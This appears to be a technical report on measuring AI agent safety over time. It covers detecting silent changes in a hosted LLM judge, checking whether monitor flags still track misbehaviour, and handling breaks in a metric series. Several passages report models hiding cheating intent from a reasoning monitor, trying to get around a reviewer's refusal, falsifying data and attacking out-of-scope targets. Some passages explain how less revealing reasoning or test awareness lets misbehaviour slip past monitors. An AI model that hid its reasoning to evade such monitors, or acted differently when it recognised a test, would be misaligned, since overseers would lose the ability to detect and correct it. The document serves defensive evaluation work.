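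If Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation, those tasks have become easier for it but not for other models. *How to game the METR plot*, another forum post, argues that this could happen without a leak. It notes that the old suite had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time. These were mainly in cybersecurity and machine learning, and AI companies train heavily in both fields. One or two extra successes could therefore raise a model's horizon considerably. The higher horizon would reflect a real gain in those fields but would be a misleading measure of other work.

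The same problem can arise in a safety test. Suppose that a new agent improves from 80% to 96% on shared scenarios about deleting files but stays at 80% on those about credentials. A single ability score can't describe this change, and the estimated difficulty of the new scenarios would depend on how many of the shared ones involve deletion. The evaluator should link each type of scenario separately, or at least check that the agent has improved by a similar amount on every type.

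A statistical model with several abilities can represent such differences, but estimating it requires a lot of data. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026), results from 12 AI models were too few to give stable estimates of more than one kind of difficulty. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI test data often differ from the human test data that statisticians designed these methods for.

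Shared tasks also stop working when models pass nearly all of them. An agent that passes 48 of 50 equally difficult scenarios has an estimated ability of 3.2, and one that passes 49 has 3.9. That gap is as large as the one between passing 50% and 67%, but it depends on a single scenario. An agent that passes all 50 has no finite estimate.

On many safety tests, most models already score near the maximum. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 0.95 on one benchmark, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.2 to 6.1. The paper presents these estimates as a way to distinguish between the safest models. They may help with that, but if only a few scenarios separate those models, a link between old and new versions of a test that relies on those scenarios will be fragile.

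*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) deals with this by generating new items close to the point where a model starts to fail and placing them on the existing scale. The new items still need some connection to the old ones, so an evaluator should add harder scenarios before current agents pass all the old ones. Once an agent passes everything, the old test can't measure how much better it is than its predecessor.

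## Detecting an unannounced judge change during live monitoring

A company can run an old and a new judge side by side only if it knows the judge has changed. Many companies use a judge hosted by another firm, which can alter the model or the software around it without notice. If the average score of the coding agent's sessions then falls, either the agent has become worse or the judge has become stricter. A company that guesses wrong could roll back an agent that hasn't become worse, or dismiss a real decline.

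Such changes are common enough to plan for. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent hourly requests to 189 hosted endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) for more than four months. They report 36 likely changes across 147 endpoints from six of the providers, or slightly more than one per endpoint per year. Providers typically present such endpoints as fixed versions. Not all of these changes would have affected a judge's scores, because new hardware can also trigger their test.

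### Anchors alongside live traffic

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a way to tell the two explanations apart while monitoring continues.

1. Before monitoring starts, the company sets aside a fixed anchor set, for example 200 items that people have scored from 0 to 1. The judge scores them too, and the average gap between judge and human becomes the baseline.
2. After every fifth live item, the current judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor. A running test raises an alarm if the gaps have moved away from the baseline in either direction.
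3. A second running test watches live traffic. A cheap judge scores every item, the hosted judge scores a random 30%, and the test combines the two through prediction-powered inference. It raises an alarm if quality in any topic falls clearly more than 0.05 below its normal level.
4. A rule turns the two alarms into a verdict. Without any alarm, the verdict is "none". If the anchor alarm comes first, or within a set waiting window after the live alarm, the verdict is "judge". If the window passes without an anchor alarm, it is "system".

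A worse agent produces worse live sessions, but it can't alter the anchors or their human scores. If the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores on the anchors changes, the judge, its prompt or its settings must have changed.

### Betting against "nothing changed"

Both running tests are e-processes, which *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) explains as a betting game. A bettor starts with a fortune of 1 and repeatedly bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. Each bet multiplies the fortune by an e-value, a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The e-process is the fortune over time. If nothing has changed, no strategy has an expected profit, so a large fortune is evidence of a change.

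To test whether the judge has become stricter, the multiplier for each anchor is:

multiplier = 1 + bet × (baseline gap − current gap)

The bettor chooses the bet before seeing the score and keeps it small enough that the multiplier can't become negative. In this invented example, the judge normally scores anchors 0.05 above the human score, and the bet is always 1.

| Anchor | Judge | Human | Gap | Multiplier | Fortune |
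| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 1.05 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | +0.25 | 0.80 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 1.30 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | −0.25 | 1.30 | 1.85 |

If the judge had not changed, the gap would average 0.05 and the multiplier would average exactly 1. Ville's inequality (1939) then limits the probability that the fortune ever reaches X to 1/X, however long the test runs. A fortune of 1.85 is therefore very weak evidence of a change. A single test with a false-alarm limit of 10% would raise the alarm at a fortune of 10. In one experiment, Li runs ten anchor tests at once, one in each direction for each of five scoring criteria, so the fortune in any one test has to reach 100 to raise the alarm.

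If the judge became 0.15 stricter and the gaps had a standard deviation of 0.25, the fortune would grow by roughly 12% per anchor. It would reach 100 after about 40 anchors, or 200 live items.

The company can look at the fortune as often as it likes and stop at any time, as long as each decision depends only on scores it has already seen. But a small fortune is not evidence that the judge is unchanged because, as Chugg and colleagues point out, a bettor who never stakes anything keeps a fortune of 1 whatever happens. The verdict "none" therefore means the tests have not found enough evidence of a change.

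Li's guarantee also requires an exact baseline. The experiments satisfy this because they replay stored scores, but a live judge gives slightly different scores each time. If each anchor's score varies by about 0.1 between runs, a baseline from one pass over 200 anchors will typically be off by 0.007. With the same spread of gaps as before, that error alone could cause a false alarm after about 58,000 live items, less than a month of the coding agent's traffic. Scoring every anchor ten times for the baseline would delay the false alarm roughly tenfold. The company could also make the anchor test ignore very small shifts, as Li's live test already does.

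### Why repeated significance tests fail

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 if the company runs it once, on a sample size fixed in advance. A dashboard that repeats the test after every new score may run it hundreds of times, and each run is another opportunity for a false alarm. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) warned about this problem in online product experiments, where people often watch results as they arrive.

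Li tried a rolling z-test, which repeatedly compares the average of the latest anchor gaps with the baseline. It raised a false alarm in 75% of unchanged streams of chatbot answers and 67% of unchanged streams of summaries. When Li changed the judge partway through, 16 of 60 alarms for chatbot answers and 10 of 60 for summaries came before the change. Li calls this test the industry default but gives no figures on how many companies use it.

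*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) found the same problem in simulated surveys with no real effect. Ordinary tests, repeated 241 times as the sample grew, gave a false positive in about 35% of simulations, while tests based on e-processes stayed below 5%. Li's streams allowed about 240 checks, so the number of checks doesn't explain their higher rate. The rate is probably higher because a rolling window discards old data, so its average keeps fluctuating, whereas the average of a growing sample settles. Even with a growing sample, the false-positive rate approaches 100% if monitoring never ends, according to *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016).

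Li's e-process raised a false alarm in 3% of runs on the same unchanged streams. Li also tried the Page–Hinkley detector, an older method that adds up deviations over time, after setting its threshold on 60 unchanged streams. Its false alarm rates were 8% and 3% in the two datasets, but it detected a switch to a slightly more lenient judge in only 8% and 40% of runs. The e-process detected the same switch in 97% and 83% of runs.

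### Why the anchor test must be faster

A stricter judge lowers the scores of both live items and anchors, so it can set off both alarms. The rule wrongly attributes the drop to the agent if the live alarm goes off first and the waiting window ends before the anchor alarm does.

Li simulated a judge that suddenly scored everything about 0.25 lower, with a waiting window of 50 items. When the judge rescored one of 200 anchors after every five live items, the anchor alarm typically came 120 items after the change, and the rule never attributed the change to the system in 60 runs on chatbot answers. With only 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 items, the alarm took 420 items, and the rule wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of the 60 runs because the live test detected it before the anchors did.

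A company that has the hosted judge score more live items therefore needs to rescore anchors more often. It can also lengthen the waiting window, which delays "system" verdicts but keeps false "judge" verdicts within the same limit. For the coding agent, which has 100,000 sessions a month, a window of 300 sessions would last only about two hours.

### Results for two judge changes

Li tested the method on 1,498 items each from HelpSteer2, a collection of chatbot answers, and TL;DR, a collection of summaries. The original judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Li replaced it with Gemini 3.5 Flash in one experiment, and in the other kept the same model but gave it a stricter prompt with an instruction to choose the lower score when in doubt. Each run contained 1,200 items, and the judge changed after the first 300.

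| Result | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New version detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Strict prompt attributed to the judge, 50-item window | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Strict prompt attributed to the judge, 300-item window | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| "System" verdict when only the system became worse | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| False "judge" verdict when nothing changed | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |

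Li reports the perfect result for summaries as 240 of 240, but the detailed results add up to only 120 runs. The 60 of 60 for chatbot answers probably includes two false alarms raised before the change, because Li's comparison of detectors gives 97% for the same configuration.

The new version was hard to detect because it was only slightly more lenient, by at most 0.07 on any criterion. The median delay was 498 items for chatbot answers and 555 for summaries. With 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 items, the method caught the change in 4 of 60 runs in each dataset. It never attributed this change to the system, but Li acknowledges that this is partly by design, since the live test reacts only to falling scores. The greater danger is that a lenient judge hides a real decline.

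The strict prompt tests attribution better because it lowers the live scores. It reduced average scores by up to 0.15 for chatbot answers and 0.23 for summaries. The larger shift for summaries set off the anchor alarm sooner, after a median of 205 items instead of 370, which explains their better result.

All the runs reshuffle the same stored scores, so they test the same two judge changes many times. They are good evidence that the method can separate a judge change of this size from a decline in the product, but weak evidence about what share of future judge changes it would catch.

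Li puts the cost at about 0.64 times that of having the hosted judge score every live item. The cheap judge accounts for 0.125, the sampled live items for 0.30 and the anchors for 0.20. The 300-item window that produced 110 correct verdicts out of 120 cost 0.68 to 0.71. These figures exclude the human labels. A version that cost 0.21 missed most declines in the product.

The live test would need a new design to detect rare misbehaviour. If unauthorised actions rose from 0.5% to 1% of sessions, the average of a score between 0 and 1 would fall by at most 0.005, far less than the test's 0.05 tolerance. The anchor test is easier to adapt because the company can include as many real cases of misbehaviour among the anchors as it wants.

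### Misleading verdicts

A "system" verdict does not show that the agent has become worse. Li's definition of a system change includes any change in the live items, so harder customer requests could lower the live scores and produce the same verdict.

The judge can also become less accurate without changing. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, repeatedly tuned a judge's prompt on online-shopping conversations and then abruptly changed the mix of conversations. In one configuration, the judge's average error rose from 0.38 to 0.67 points on a five-point scale, although its model and prompt stayed the same across the shift. Frozen anchors could not have revealed this increase. The error was 0.72 after another round of tuning and 0.48 after a second. Kleinkop and colleagues tested only one benchmark, with immediate and reliable human feedback, so recovery could be slower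 in practice.

Anchors also miss judge changes that affect only new kinds of content. Suppose the coding agent starts working in a programming language that doesn't appear in the anchors, and an update makes the judge stricter about that language. Live scores fall, the anchor scores stay the same, and the company blames the agent. Anchors can mislead even on familiar content. Zhang and Yang found that some judges shifted by different amounts on the anchors and on a wider pool.

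A company can reduce the risk of missing a judge change by having the judge rescore, each week, a random sample of the previous week's live sessions. An unchanged judge should give about the same scores as before. The sample includes new kinds of content soon after they appear, but it can't reveal a judge change that happened before that content appeared.

Because the anchor test measures the average gap, it can also miss an update that makes the judge more lenient towards misconduct and stricter towards harmless sessions. The company should therefore run separate anchor tests for real cases of misconduct and for harmless sessions.

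A "judge" verdict does not rule out a decline in the system itself. In half of the 120 strict-prompt runs for each dataset, Li also made the system worse but still counted "judge" as the correct answer, so 53 of the 110 correct verdicts for chatbot answers, and 60 of the 120 for summaries, left a real decline unreported. Li argues that a changed judge makes the live alarm untrustworthy. That is a good reason to suspend judgement about the agent, but not to conclude that it has not declined. The next step is to have the new judge rescore stored sessions from before the change, so that one judge has scored both periods.

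### Refreshing the anchors

Human labels can become outdated. If the company rewrites its policy on what an agent may do without permission, a judge that follows the new policy will disagree with the old labels. Li recommends relabelling anchors periodically but leaves open how to do it.

Replacing all the anchors at once and measuring a new baseline can hide slow drift. If the judge becomes 0.01 stricter every quarter and the company replaces every anchor each quarter, each new baseline will include the latest shift. After a year the judge will be 0.04 stricter, but it will never have moved more than about 0.01 from its current baseline. It is safer to keep perhaps half of the anchors permanently, with their original baseline, and replace the rest in batches.

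Before retiring a batch of anchors, the company should have the same judge score the old and new anchors in the same week. People should label the new anchors mixed with some old ones, without knowing which are which. If they label the old ones differently than before, the human standard has changed and the company has to relabel the permanent anchors too.

The running test can continue when the anchors are refreshed. The company calculates a separate baseline for the new anchors while the judge still appears unchanged, then keeps betting with its existing fortune. If the company reset the fortune to 1 each quarter, with a 10% false-alarm limit each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year could reach 40%.

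### Simpler safeguards

A company can most reliably prevent an unannounced change by downloading an open-weight judge and running it on its own servers with fixed software and settings. If a hosted judge is better, the company can still use it and have the downloaded one score a sample of the same live sessions. If only the hosted judge's scores fall, that judge probably changed.

Choosing a dated version of a hosted model is less reliable. In May 2025, Google announced that the 03-25 version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro preview now pointed to the newer 05-06 one. A user reported on Google's developer forum that the switch seemed to have taken effect briefly and then stopped (*What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?*, 2025). The responses still carried the 03-25 identifier. A company that stores this identifier with every score, along with the prompt and settings, can at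 least find announced changes and redirects of this kind. But the identifier may stay the same when a provider changes its software or compresses the model to save money.

The method that Chauvin and colleagues used on hosted endpoints can detect some of these hidden changes. It repeatedly sends the letter "x", requests one token (a word or part of a word) in reply, and compares the average log probabilities that the model assigns to possible replies. These averages fluctuate even when the model is unchanged, so a difference alone does not show that the model has changed. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly sampling costs about 14 cents a year. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the same problem for users who can only send requests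 and read replies. A positive result is a reason to rescore the anchors, because it does not show whether the judge's scores have shifted, by how much, or in which direction.

These checks have the same problem with repeated testing. An hourly test at the 5% level would raise about 440 false alarms a year. Scheduled rescoring involves far fewer tests, and as few as 20 items were usually enough to detect the larger shifts in the essay study. But if a company rescored its anchors weekly and tested at the 5% level each time, it would have about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming independent checks. Testing at the 0.1% level would reduce this to about 5% but require more anchors to detect the same shift.

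If monitoring has a fixed end date, it can be more efficient to use a group sequential design, which sets alarm thresholds in advance for a limited number of checks. In *Let Them Peek*, a paper from Meta, Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026) argue that methods designed for unlimited monitoring are too cautious here because they reserve part of their false-alarm allowance for checks that will never happen. Their design reduced the average length of product experiments from 14 days to about eight, but they have not yet published a direct comparison with methods for unlimited monitoring. A group sequential design would suit a company that plans four weekly checks after a release better than one that monitors its judge indefinitely.

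## Checking that a proxy still tracks the behaviour

A metric can stop reflecting the behaviour a company cares about even if the monitoring instrument doesn't change. Rescoring old anchors doesn't reveal this. A changed instrument can also measure something different under the old name. For example, OpenAI's misalignment flags now cover 11 categories of behaviour instead of six, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

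### What common proxies stand for

| Proxy | What it stands for | What else moves it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor flags | Misbehaviour in sessions | How openly the agent acts and reasons |
| User complaints and ratings | Errors and harm that users experience | What users notice, and how easily they can complain |
| Refusals | Unwillingness to help with harmful requests | The mix of requests, and refusals of harmless ones |
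| Stated reasoning | Why the agent acted as it did | How much the agent writes down |
| Stated test awareness | Whether the agent recognises a test | How much the agent writes down |
| Incident reports | Harm in the world | Press attention and disclosure rules |

User complaints are better for finding errors than for counting them. OpenAI tests factual accuracy on conversations in which users of its earlier models reported an error, and warns that error rates in those conversations are much higher than in normal use. A test built from an older model's errors will also make a newer model look more accurate if the two make the same number of errors but on different questions.

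An incident database can gain entries without any harm occurring. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (OECD, 2026) is an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards. The press coverage it is based on reported the model's release but no harm from the model.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Medical researchers face the same problem with surrogate endpoints, which are quick measurements that stand in for an outcome such as survival. Under Prentice's strict 1989 standard, quoted in *Informed decision‐making*, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome.

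A correlation between surrogate and outcome doesn't meet this standard. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes whether patients with a better surrogate result do better later from whether treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the outcome.

A proxy can predict an outcome in individuals but barely predict a treatment's effect on that outcome. Across 12 trials with 11,955 breast cancer patients who received drugs before surgery, those whose tumours disappeared completely had a 56% lower rate of relapse and similar events than the others. But a treatment's effect on how often tumours disappeared explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those events.

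For a monitored agent, a session corresponds to a patient and a new release to a treatment. One month of data can show that flagged sessions contain more harm than unflagged ones. To show that releases with fewer flags also cause less harm, a company needs several releases and a separate measure of harm for each.

Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why the second link can fail, and each has a counterpart in monitoring.

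- A treatment can affect survival directly as well as through the surrogate. Similarly, a new agent may raise fewer flags but have broader permissions, so that its remaining mistakes do more damage.
- A common cause can produce the correlation. Long, difficult sessions may contain both more flags and more damage, in which case preventing the flags would not prevent the damage.
- Doctors may change a patient's treatment after seeing the surrogate result. If a company pauses every flagged session for review, an agent that raises fewer flags is also interrupted less often.

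In extreme cases the surrogate improves while the outcome gets worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats, which were associated with cardiac death. Regulators approved it, but later trials found that it increased the risk of cardiac death. Under international guidelines for drug trials, researchers therefore look for evidence that treatment effects on the surrogate match effects on the outcome, according to *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*.

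### An example with fewer flags and more harm

Suppose a monitor relies mainly on a coding agent's written reasoning. It flags 90% of unauthorised actions that the agent mentions in its reasoning, 20% of those the agent doesn't mention, and 0.1% of harmless sessions. The company then releases a new agent that writes less.

| Per 100,000 sessions | Old agent | New agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised actions | 500 | 600 |
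| Mentioned in the reasoning | 400 | 250 |
| Mentioned and flagged | 360 | 225 |
| Not mentioned but flagged | 20 | 70 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 100 | 99 |
| All flags | 480 | 394 |

Flags fall by 18% while unauthorised actions rise by 20%. The monitor has not changed, but its sensitivity has dropped from 76% to 49% because the new agent produces less for it to read.

Flags remain strongly correlated with unauthorised actions within each release. About 79% of the old agent's flagged sessions contain an unauthorised action, compared with 0.12% of its unflagged ones. For the new agent, the figures are 75% and 0.31%. A company that checked only whether flagged sessions were worse than unflagged ones would conclude that the monitor still worked.

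### Training against the monitor

Flags are especially likely to stop tracking misbehaviour when developers train an agent to avoid them. If the agent loses points for every flag, it can avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by misbehaving in a way that the monitor misses. In a 2025 study of reward hacking, OpenAI penalised a model when a monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. The model learned to hide its intention but continued to cheat.

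Reasoning can also become less useful to a monitor without such a penalty. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, warns that its usefulness may not survive changes in training methods, data or scale. OpenAI earlier found that reasoning models struggled to control their written reasoning even when they knew about the monitor, but GPT-6 Astra has much more control. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the reasoning directly, and is still investigating the cause. A developer's assurance that it never trained on the monitor's verdicts is therefore useful, but not sufficient to show that the proxy still tracks the behaviour.

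Selection has a similar effect. If a company trains 20 versions of an agent and releases the one with the fewest flags, it favours versions whose misbehaviour the monitor misses. The company should keep at least one test that it does not use for training or selection.

OpenAI created several tests after Astra finished training. One begins just after an automatic reviewer has refused to let the agent take an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. Astra can't have trained on this test, although its training may have included similar situations.

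### Recognising a test

An agent that recognises a test may behave differently than in real use. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that a model's stated test awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. Such figures depend heavily on the definition of awareness. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured GPT-5.2's awareness in three ways.

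| Measure | Alignment tests | Real use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A separate model classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| The reasoning discusses grading or oversight | 61.9–76.0% | 0.12% |

The same model could thus have a "test awareness" of 1% or 100%, and a company that switched measures without saying so could report a large change. The first measure shows only that a model can recognise the transcript as a test when asked. As *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, this does not show whether the tested model recognised the test while answering the original prompt.

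Stated awareness is only a lower bound on actual awareness, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), because models may recognise a test without writing that down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six open-weight models. In all six, a simple classifier could use this activity to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. This shows that the models represent the difference internally, but not that they act on it.

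The evidence on whether they do is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which compliance differed by more than 1% between the two conditions in only five of 25 models, and another in which stated awareness had little effect on behaviour. But when Anthropic suppressed stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model sometimes became more likely to take misaligned actions in tests that tempted it to.

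An evaluator can calculate the largest effect that stated awareness could have on a comparison between two models. In Apollo Research's tests, Astra stated that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. If both models misbehaved equally often when they didn't state awareness, and never when they did, Astra's measured rate of misbehaviour would be 19% lower than GPT-5.5's.

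Some differences between models are far larger. In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36%. But the calculation leaves out unstated awareness, which could have a larger effect. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, given its high awareness and the short testing period.

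Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in simulated cybersecurity tasks and often considered that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake, the test overstates the danger in real use. The institute does not yet know how much this belief affected Astra's actions.

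### Less informative reasoning

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. It also claims that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. The second claim affects how the first should be read, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' reasoning.

OpenAI had both models, Sol and Astra, continue the same 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's work, and used the same monitor to rate the results. Serious misbehaviour means something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. The monitor flagged it 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. This difference is at least 3.8 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

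If Astra had really misbehaved as often as Sol, the monitor's sensitivity would have had to be 53% lower for Astra (for example, 42% instead of 90%), assuming that false alarms did not fall. Astra's reasoning was generally less revealing in OpenAI's other tests, but those tests used different tasks, so we can't use them to work out how far sensitivity dropped here.

A drop of 53% seems unlikely for the most conspicuous actions. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can recognise many highly destructive actions without reading the reasoning. Monitors that saw only actions also did better on Astra than on Sol overall, although OpenAI attributes part of the difference to mistakes the monitor made about Sol.

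The evidence for an improvement in milder misbehaviour is weaker. Mild flags fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, which a 30% drop in sensitivity could explain by itself. Mild cases often involve overstated confidence or success, which may be harder to recognise from actions alone. Flags for credential searches became more frequent, probably because of a real increase, since less informative reasoning would tend to hide it.

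OpenAI also checked whether test awareness explained the fall in serious flags. Astra stated awareness in 9.6% of tasks and Sol in 2.8%, which could lower Astra's rate by at most about 7% under the same assumptions as before. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model stated awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is good evidence that stated awareness doesn't explain the fall, but a model that writes less may leave more of its awareness unstated.

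### Checking the proxy

The table applies four checks to the invented example.

| Check | Old agent | New agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real cases in 10,000 unflagged sessions | 12 | 31 |
| Inserted cases caught, same 100 each time | 76 | 76 |
| Inserted cases caught, 100 typical of each agent | 76 | 49 |
| Flags from a monitor that sees only actions | 400 | 459 |
| Flags predicted by a perfectly realistic test | 480 | 394 |

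For a blind review, people read random unflagged sessions from both agents without knowing which agent produced them or what the monitor decided. The company mixes in some flagged sessions to keep the monitor's verdict hidden. The increase from 12 cases to 31 is about 2.9 standard errors, so the monitor almost certainly misses more cases than before. Reviewers should check the agent's actions and their results, because relying on the agent's reasoning could make them miss the same cases as the monitor. They still can't recognise some sandbagging or see sessions that the company didn't record.

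Inserting known cases into the stream of sessions takes much less work, and is especially useful when the monitor finds nothing. OpenAI has a severity level for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and it has only appeared in false alarms and in synthetic tests of the monitor. Without those tests, a count of zero could mean that the monitor could not recognise such plans.

In the example, inserting the same 100 cases each month reveals nothing. The cases come from the old agent, which mentioned most of its unauthorised actions, so the monitor continues to catch 76 of them. The company needs new cases written in the new agent's style. Even these can't show that the monitor misses a kind of misbehaviour nobody thought to insert. The company also has to remove the inserted cases from its published count.

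A second measure is most useful if it has different weaknesses from the first. Suppose another monitor checks only actions and catches 60% of real cases from either agent, with the same false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Its flags rise by 15% while the first monitor's fall by 18%. At least one of the monitors must be misleading, but the disagreement alone isn't enough to tell which one.

Sometimes the measures agree, as when Astra did better than Sol on several very different ones. Astra never attacked a planted target that Sol attacked in 55.4% of runs. In simulated office work under the default rules for asking the user's permission, its rate of harmful outcomes was 3.0%, compared with 8.0% for Sol. Together with the coding comparison, these results make a real improvement likely, though its size varies between measures. But they all come from tests or simulations, so a model's unstated awareness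 of being tested could affect every result.

### Comparing test and deployment rates

A company can also check whether a test predicts what happens after release. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5 models using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases.

1. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply.
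2. An LLM judge labelled these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, which gave a predicted rate for each.
3. After the release, the same judge labelled real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compared the rates.

When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time in the categories that OpenAI's usual tests also covered. Those tests, which consist of prompts that had caused problems before, predicted it correctly only 54% of the time, little better than guessing. They are a poor proxy for how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use, though they may still be valuable for finding serious failures.

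The simulation also made large errors. One behaviour, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web, occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, but the simulation had predicted 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools responded. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

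Agreement between the test and real use does not show that either figure is correct. In the example, a perfectly realistic test would predict 394 flags for the new agent, and the company would observe 394 after release. Both figures would omit the same unauthorised actions because the same monitor produced them. The method is also unlikely to find very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that one million simulated conversations would probably not contain a catastrophe that happens once in ten million.

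### When an imperfect proxy still shows the direction

A monitor that misses many cases can still show whether behaviour is improving, as long as it keeps missing about the same share. In the example, real cases rose by 20%, but sensitivity fell by 35%, so the number of flagged real cases fell. That number would have risen if sensitivity had stayed above 63%. A company can therefore trust the direction of a change in flagged cases without knowing the exact sensitivity, if it has evidence that sensitivity changed by less than the amount that would explain the whole change.

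This reasoning also requires the false-alarm rate, the coverage and the agent's opportunities to misbehave to stay roughly the same. It is least reliable if the developer used the monitor's verdicts to train or select the agent, because the monitor's sensitivity is then likely to fall along with the number of flags.

Large changes in a proxy are easier to trust than small ones. In 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation in Williams and colleagues' study predicted GPT-5.4's rates better than an assumption of no change did. It did so in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues attribute this partly to a fixed bias in the simulation, which matters most when the real change is small. Simulating both the old and the new model should remove much of such a bias. OpenAI did this when it compared Sol and Astra.

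Medical researchers can estimate how large an improvement in a surrogate must be to make harm unlikely. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe a method that calculates this from earlier trials with data on both the surrogate and the true outcome. They also show that even when a treatment's effects on the two are strongly correlated, some risk of harm remains if the effects are small. An AI company would need similar data from several past releases, and few are likely to have enough.

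The link between a proxy and the behaviour it tracks can weaken even after it has been well tested. In advanced colorectal cancer, a treatment's effect on how long patients lived without their disease progressing once explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the figure was 46%. Buyse and colleagues cite this as an example of how new treatments after progression can weaken such a link. A company should therefore repeat its checks when it changes how it trains the agent or how it responds to flags, even if the monitor stays the same.

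## Deciding whether to continue, adjust or break the series, and reporting it

After comparing an old and a new instrument, an operator has to decide what to do with the figures it has already published.

| What the overlap shows | What to do | What to publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The difference is too small to alter any decision based on the metric | Continue the series | The date of the change and the measured difference |
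| The difference is larger, but stable and precisely measured | Adjust the old figures and any limits | The conversion and its margin of error |
| The instruments rank the sessions differently | Rescore the old sessions with the new instrument | The original and the rescored figures |
| The difference is unstable or unknown, and rescoring is impossible | Mark a break in series | Two separate lines, with no claim about change across the gap |

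A difference is stable if it is about the same across agents, kinds of session and weeks. If the overlap is too short to tell, the operator should extend it before choosing.

Equal totals justify continuing only the total. A breakdown by type of misconduct may still need rescoring or a break.

### Setting an equivalence margin

Operators often continue a series because they found "no significant difference" between the instruments. This is weak evidence, because a small enough test will show no significant difference between almost any two monitors. Suppose the coding-agent company had tried its new monitor on only 500 sessions. The old monitor would flag about two of them and the new one about four. Even if the new monitor flagged three sessions that the old one didn't, and the old one flagged none that the new one didn't, a split that uneven would occur by chance a quarter of the time.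 The company would find no significant difference, although the new monitor raises 73% more flags on the new agent.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by treating the instruments as different until the data rule out a difference as large as a set margin. The company sets this margin before the test, as the largest difference it can tolerate. The instruments pass if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between minus and plus the margin.

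The margin should depend on the decision the metric is used for. Suppose the company releases an agent only if the monitor flags at most 0.6% of its sessions. The old monitor flags 0.439% of the new agent's sessions, 0.161 points below the limit, so a margin of 0.05 points would be reasonable. To track the improvement between the two agents, which is only 0.060 points under the old monitor, the company would need a smaller margin, perhaps 0.02 points.

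The next table applies both margins to a different change, a minor update to the old monitor's prompt. The figures are again invented.

| Sessions scored twice | Flagged only before / only after the update | Difference (points) | 90% interval | Significant at 5%? | Within ±0.05? | Within ±0.02? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
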